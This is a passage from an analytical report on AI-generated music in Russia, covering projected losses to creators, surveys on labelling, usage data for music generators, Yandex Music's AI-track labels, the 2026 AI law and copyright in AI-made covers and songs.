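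Royalty dilution alone couldn't cause a 20% loss if AI listening stayed near its current level. AI songs would have to take a fifth of the plays that earn money, and at Deezer they had at most 3% of all plays, most of them fraudulent. BFM.ru's *Spotify начнет маркировать профили ИИ-артистов осенью* (2026) cites unnamed data that AI accounts for up to 50% of new music on Russian and foreign services, but that is again a share of new music, not of plays. The Perm forecast makes more sense if the labels expect AI listening to grow enormously, or if they also earn money from recording and composing for clients who could now use a song generator.

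HSE researchers Leonid Gokhberg and Daniil Kudrin made a much larger estimate, that generative AI could cost Russian creators up to one trillion roubles by 2030. This figure, too, is a potential loss, and it covers all the creative professions, so it can't be compared with musicians' income.

Checking the Perm forecast would require comparing the labels' income with what they would have earned without AI, because their income could grow even if AI songs took some of it. J'son & Partners estimates that Russian streaming revenue grew by about 35% in 2025. If a label's royalties would have grown at that rate without AI, and AI songs took 2% of the pool, its royalties would still have risen by about 32%.

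## How do Russian listeners, streaming services and lawmakers respond?

In two surveys from 2026, large majorities of Russians wanted AI music labelled, but respondents were divided on whether artists should use AI at all. Yandex Music, the largest Russian streaming service, began labelling tracks in September. Russian law lets artists decide whether to label their work, and probably gives them no copyright in a cover they generated from a prompt and didn't change.

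### What listeners say they want

(Uni)verse, a music marketing bureau, published its survey in July 2026, and Piter.tv reported the results. KION Music, a streaming service owned by the telecoms company MTS, published one with the technology site Hi-Tech Mail in November. Sostav's *59% опрошенных россиян выступают против использования ИИ в искусстве* (2026) reported those results.

| Subject | (Uni)verse | KION Music and Hi-Tech Mail |
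|---|---|---|
| Respondents | Residents of Moscow, St Petersburg and other cities of over a million people | Described only as Russians |
| Labels | Over 75% want a label on tracks made entirely by AI | 93% want AI-made content marked in some way |
| Music | 43% see no problem with AI music if it is good; about a third approve of generating it | 25% accept AI in music |
| Pictures | 48% favour AI visuals | 18% accept AI in fine art |
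| Creative work in general | No figure reported | 59% say creative professionals shouldn't use AI; 60% say it lowers society's cultural level |

Neither article gives the number of respondents or explains how the organisers found them, so readers cannot calculate a margin of error or judge the selection bias.

In KION's survey, 59% opposed creative professionals using AI in their work. In (Uni)verse's, which asked people to imagine AI music that sounds good, 43% saw no problem with it. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the other 57% in (Uni)verse's survey either saw a problem or weren't sure, which is close to KION's 59%. The match could be a coincidence, though, because the questions were so different. KION's also covered novelists and theatre directors, and someone could enjoy an AI song and still think a novelist should write without AI.

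Wording affected support within the (Uni)verse survey, which was 43% when the question was about good AI music and about a third when it was about generating music with AI. The lower figure is the closest match to KION's 25% who accept AI in music. The remaining gap of about eight points could come from the choice of respondents, the four months between the surveys or smaller differences in wording.

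The gap for pictures is 30 points, probably due mostly to the wording of the questions. (Uni)verse asked about visual content in the music industry, such as covers and videos, while KION asked about fine art. A listener may accept an AI-made cover for a single but object to an AI-made painting.

KION's 93% is also a poor guide to how many people want labels on songs. It covers any content made with AI, presumably including fake photographs and videos, and labelling "in some way" is a weak requirement. The question in the Deezer and Ipsos survey of November 2026 was closer to (Uni)verse's. *Deezer-Studie* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) reports that 79% of the survey's 1,000 German respondents wanted clear labels on music generated entirely by AI. Respondents in the two countries therefore gave similar answers to similar questions, and support in Russia for labelling fully AI-made songs is probably closer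 to three quarters than nine tenths.

### Can listeners tell what they are hearing?

KION also asked whether people could tell AI music from the work of real performers. Only 28% said they always could, 46% said sometimes, and 26% noticed no difference. Yet 77% said they had no AI tracks in their playlists, and 23% said they listened to them.

Many of the 77% who reported having no AI tracks can't be sure, because only 28% of respondents claimed always to recognise AI music. Even if all of the 28% were among the 77%, at least 49% of respondents reported having no AI tracks without claiming that ability. The 23% is best read as the share who knowingly listen to AI music. Some of the 28% may be wrong too, since they would never learn about the songs that fooled them.

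Respondents were most resistant to AI performances of classical music, which 22% were not prepared to hear. Singer-songwriter music followed at 15%, then chanson, a Russian popular genre, at 12% and rock at 11%. The shares for all seven published genres add up to about 87%, so KION may have asked respondents to pick only one, and the low figures don't necessarily mean that most people would accept AI rock.

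Listeners who want to know whether AI was used won't necessarily pay to avoid it. In the KION survey, 37% said they would pay more for music, films and other works made without AI, while 63% would not. The real share may be lower, since people tend to overstate in surveys what they would pay. Labels are therefore the cheaper way for a streaming service to satisfy these listeners.

### What people do with music AI

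Although opinion was mostly sceptical, Russians were spending more time on AI music services. In June 2026, the mobile operator Yota published figures based on anonymised subscriber data. According to Ведомости's *Россияне стали тратить на 45% больше времени в музыкальных нейросетях* (2026), subscribers had spent 45% more time on such services since the start of the year than in the same period of 2025, and data traffic had risen by more than 20%.

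CNews describes the same figures as growth "since the start of 2026", which could mean growth since January. The difference is large, because a 45% rise in five months would, at that rate, more than double the time in a year. The comparison with 2025 is the safer reading, and it fits better with another figure in the CNews article, a rise of nearly a quarter since May 2025, although the article doesn't make clear what rose.

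In Yota's figures, Suno had 73% of the audience and 94% of the time spent. Vocal Remover, an assistive tool that separates stems, had about 20% of the audience but very little of the time, and Udio had about 3% of the audience. If few people used more than one service, the average Suno user spent nearly six times as long on it as the average user of another service did on theirs. This may be because isolating a voice takes a few minutes, while someone can spend an evening generating versions of a song.

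Yota's data avoid one weakness of surveys because they don't depend on subscribers remembering or admitting that they use AI. But they cover only traffic on Yota's own network, so they miss any use of Suno over home Wi-Fi, and Yota's customers may differ from other Russians. The data also can't distinguish a professional making a demo from a teenager making a birthday song, or ten new users from one existing user who stays ten times as long. They don't cover people who play AI songs on a streaming service.

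The growth doesn't contradict the surveys either. If two in every 100 subscribers used music AI in 2025 and the time per user stayed the same in 2026, a 45% rise would bring the number to about three in 100, and the other 97 could all disapprove. The 45% figure measures only growth, and the real share of subscribers who use music AI is unknown.

Some AI music has still reached a large audience. CNews links the growth to covers of well-known songs in imitated voices, such as the Russian pop song «Седая ночь» in Kanye West's voice. It reports 29 million plays for that version on Shazam, an app better known for identifying songs.

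### How Yandex Music labels AI tracks

Yandex Music announced its plan for labelling AI use on 13 August 2026. According to Izvestia's *Четкая метка* (2026), it intended to let artists and rights holders tell listeners about AI use, but was still discussing the approach with rights holders and collecting data on AI tracks. BFM.ru described labelling as voluntary for artists.

The labels appeared less than four weeks later, on 8 September, with stricter rules. Sostav's *«Яндекс Музыка» ввела маркировку ИИ-треков* (2026) reports that rights holders must now supply the information. The system works as follows:

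1. The rights holder, usually the artist or a label, declares whether AI made all or part of the track.
2. The track's description can then show that AI was used fully or partly.
3. If the rights holder has supplied no information and Yandex Music thinks AI use is highly likely, the description warns that the track was possibly created with AI.

Yandex Music also uses listener reports and its own detection software, so it may label more tracks over time. Listeners can choose a "Less AI" setting («Меньше ИИ»), which reduces mainly AI-made music in their recommendations.

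The word "possibly" is sensible, because even a good detector wrongly flags many tracks when most of the music it checks is human. Yandex Music estimates that tracks made wholly or partly with AI make up 4.4% of its catalogue. Suppose a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of human tracks. Among 100,000 tracks, it would correctly flag 4,180 of the 4,400 AI tracks and wrongly flag 956 of the 95,600 human ones, so nearly one in five flagged tracks would be human. Among new releases, where Yandex Music puts the AI share at about 27%, fewer than 3% of the flagged tracks would be human. The error rates are invented, but the example shows why a warning on an old recording deserves more doubt than one on a new release.

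A detector that examines the sound also can't find every use of AI. If a chatbot wrote the lyrics, or a band learned an AI-composed melody and played it live, the recording may contain no trace of AI. Only the artist can disclose those uses, and musicians who hide their use of AI from colleagues may also hide it from Yandex Music. Reports from listeners may not help much, since only about a quarter of KION's respondents said they could always recognise AI music.

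Declaring AI use could also reduce an artist's plays. The "Less AI" setting applies to music made mainly with AI, so an artist who generated a whole song has a reason to declare only partial use. An artist who declares that they used no AI may also avoid the "possibly" warning, because that warning is for tracks without information from the rights holder. In its announcement, Yandex Music doesn't explain what happens when the detector's result contradicts a declaration.

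It is also unclear how much AI use makes a track "partly" AI. Yandex Music's estimate of 27% includes tracks on which musicians used AI at separate stages, which, taken literally, would include mastering and cleaning up a vocal. But 27% is far below the 79% of respondents who reported technical uses in LANDR's survey, so Yandex Music may not count most technical help or may not know about it.

Some of the new rules apply whether or not anyone used AI. Yandex Music now bans mass releases of near-identical tracks, manipulation of search and recommendations, artificially sped-up or slowed-down versions, and imitations of famous performers' voices. The ban on imitations seems to cover «Седая ночь» in Kanye West's voice, even if the track is honestly labelled.

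Zvuk isn't known to have introduced a comparable label or to require artists to declare AI use. Disclosure matters more for Zvuk than for a service that only distributes other people's music, because Zvuk's users can share songs they make with its generator, Single. It is unclear whether recipients see a notice that a shared song was made with AI.

### What the law requires

Russia's first law on AI, Federal Law No. 243-FZ, took effect on 1 September 2026, but its labelling rules start on 1 March 2027. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on 8 July, and President Putin signed it on 26 July. Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how labelling changed from an obligation to an option while the bill was before parliament. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026)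 also describes labelling as a right of the person using the model. An artist who posts an AI video may add a notice but doesn't have to.

Russia's first AI law places its duties on companies. sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains that owners of large AI models must make it possible to put a warning into the sound, video or images their models generate. Large online platforms must let users add a warning when they post such material. The platforms don't have to look for AI content themselves, according to a media specialist quoted in Izvestia's *Кнопка для нейросети* (2026). As of August, the authorities had introduced no specific penalties for breaking the law.

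A platform has this duty only if it meets four conditions, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). People must use it to create personal pages and share information. It must also carry information in Russian or another language of Russia's peoples, be able to show advertising aimed at consumers in Russia, and have more than 500,000 Russian users a day. A large social network clearly fits. A music service is harder to classify, since artists often deliver their songs through a distributor and a subscription service may not carry advertising. Yandex Music's labels come from its own rules, so they don't depend on whether it meets these conditions.

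The law also applies only to large foundation models, which must have at least 1 billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts), serve as a basis for other software and suit many tasks. Thotahewage and Tarasenko's examples include ChatGPT and Sber's GigaChat. A program that only makes songs may fail the last condition however large it is, so the law might not apply to it, though it would apply to a chatbot that draws cover art.

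The law's rules on AI training may matter more to musicians than its labelling rules. From 1 March 2027, developers can train Russian models officially approved as "sovereign" or "national" on copyrighted works without asking the owners, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available. Denuo expects this use to be free because the law doesn't mention payment. Developers still can't bypass a paywall or subscription, so a song posted openly is more exposed to training than one available only to subscribers.

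Parliament has considered stricter rules on labelling AI content. In June 2026 the Duma rejected a bill on compulsory labels because deputies thought it would be hard to put into practice, according to Sostav. Four deputies introduced another bill on 17 August. Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Контент, созданный фундаментальными моделями ИИ, предложили маркировать* (2026) says the bill covers content that foundation models create or alter. RIA Novosti's *В Госдуму внесли проект о маркировке материалов, созданных с помощью ИИ* (2026) reports that the deputies, from the Communist faction, want to make those who provide access to large models responsible for labelling. CNews reported that a working group's draft amendments to the AI law and the Civil Code could instead make users label AI images, sound and video. Neither the August bill nor the draft amendments are known to have become law by December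 2026.

### Who owns an AI-made cover or song?

The new AI law leaves copyright in works created by AI to the Civil Code. An earlier version of the bill had rules on this, but Denuo reports that the drafters removed them after a presidential council on civil legislation criticised the bill. Experts had warned that parts of the bill contradicted the Civil Code and undermined the foundations of copyright.

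Under the Civil Code, an author is a person whose creative work produced the result. *Правовые аспекты использования искусственного интеллекта в музыкальной сфере* (Rudenko, 2025) describes how the Supreme Court applied this principle in 2019. The court said that a person who uses technical equipment can still be an author, but that copyright doesn't cover what a machine produces without any human creative activity, such as footage from an automatic camera that records traffic and other minor offences. The court also told judges to presume that a work is creative until someone proves otherwise.

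Rudenko, a legal scholar at Tula State University, applies this to music by dividing the work of an AI user into four steps:

1. The user decides to create a piece.
2. The user writes a prompt that fits the idea.
3. The user compares the results and chooses one.
4. The user changes the result, builds it into a larger work, or gives the AI their own work to start from.

She argues that the first three steps resemble commissioning a song. A client also has the idea, describes it and approves the final version, but rarely claims to be a co-author. In her view, only the fourth step makes the AI user an author. She suggests that someone who stops after the third could have rights similar to a producer's, including the right to exploit the song, but could not call themselves its author. This is a scholar's proposal, and a Russian court might set a different threshold for authorship.

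Writing prompts can take a lot of skill and effort, but Rudenko cites an American case in which that wasn't enough for copyright. Jason Allen used more than 100 prompts over more than a week to make a picture that won an art competition in Colorado. The US Copyright Office refused to register it because even detailed prompts didn't give him enough control over the result. The decision doesn't bind Russian courts, but it follows the same reasoning as Rudenko's test. A prompt such as "an empty tram at night" gives an artist even less control, since repeating it produces a different picture.

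A generator's terms of use can't fully replace copyright. From March 2027, providers of large models must tell users who owns the rights to the output. But a contract binds only the company and the user, so if no copyright exists, it can't stop a stranger from copying the output. Rudenko describes the terms for Nikolai Ironov, an AI logo designer from Artemy Lebedev's Russian studio. The studio grants customers an exclusive licence to their logos for the whole term of protection. But it doesn't guarantee that the logos qualify for copyright, and it warns that they won't be fully original without the customer's own creative contribution.

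### A human-made song with an AI cover

The case closest to Zvuk's findings is a singer who writes and records her own song but generates the cover art with AI. Using AI for the cover doesn't affect her copyright in the song, but her rights in the image depend on how she made it.

| Release | Copyright | Yandex Music label |
|---|---|---|
| Human song; cover generated from a prompt and left unchanged | Song: yes. Cover: probably none | Apparently none |
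| Human song; artist's own drawing, tidied up with AI | Song: yes. Cover: yes | Apparently none |
| Human song with AI-generated drums | Yes, though perhaps not in the drums alone | Partly AI |
| Song generated from the artist's own lyrics | Lyrics: yes. Music: uncertain | Fully or partly AI |
| Song generated from a short prompt | Probably none | Fully AI |

The copyright column is based on Rudenko's test. The band In Progress would pass because it sketched its own cover before using AI to make it square. The singer could strengthen her claim by painting over the generated picture or combining it with her own photographs, and by keeping the drafts.

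If another act copied her unchanged cover, the presumption of creativity would help her at first, because the copier would have to prove that she had added nothing creative. That might be difficult without her prompts and drafts, unless she had already said publicly that AI made the picture. Labelling the cover as AI-made could therefore weaken her claim to it, which gives artists another reason not to disclose their use of AI.

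Yandex Music's announcement is about AI used to make tracks and doesn't mention cover art or videos. Many musicians in Zvuk's survey use AI only for promotion, so their releases would probably carry no label. Most people in the (Uni)verse survey might accept that, since they were asked about labels for tracks made entirely by AI. KION's respondents wanted AI-made content marked, which, taken literally, includes cover art.

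The singer has no legal duty to label the cover either. From March 2027, a large social network must let her add a notice when she posts a picture or video made by a model covered by the law, but she doesn't have to add one. The Communist deputies' bill would require the model's provider to mark the picture before she used it.
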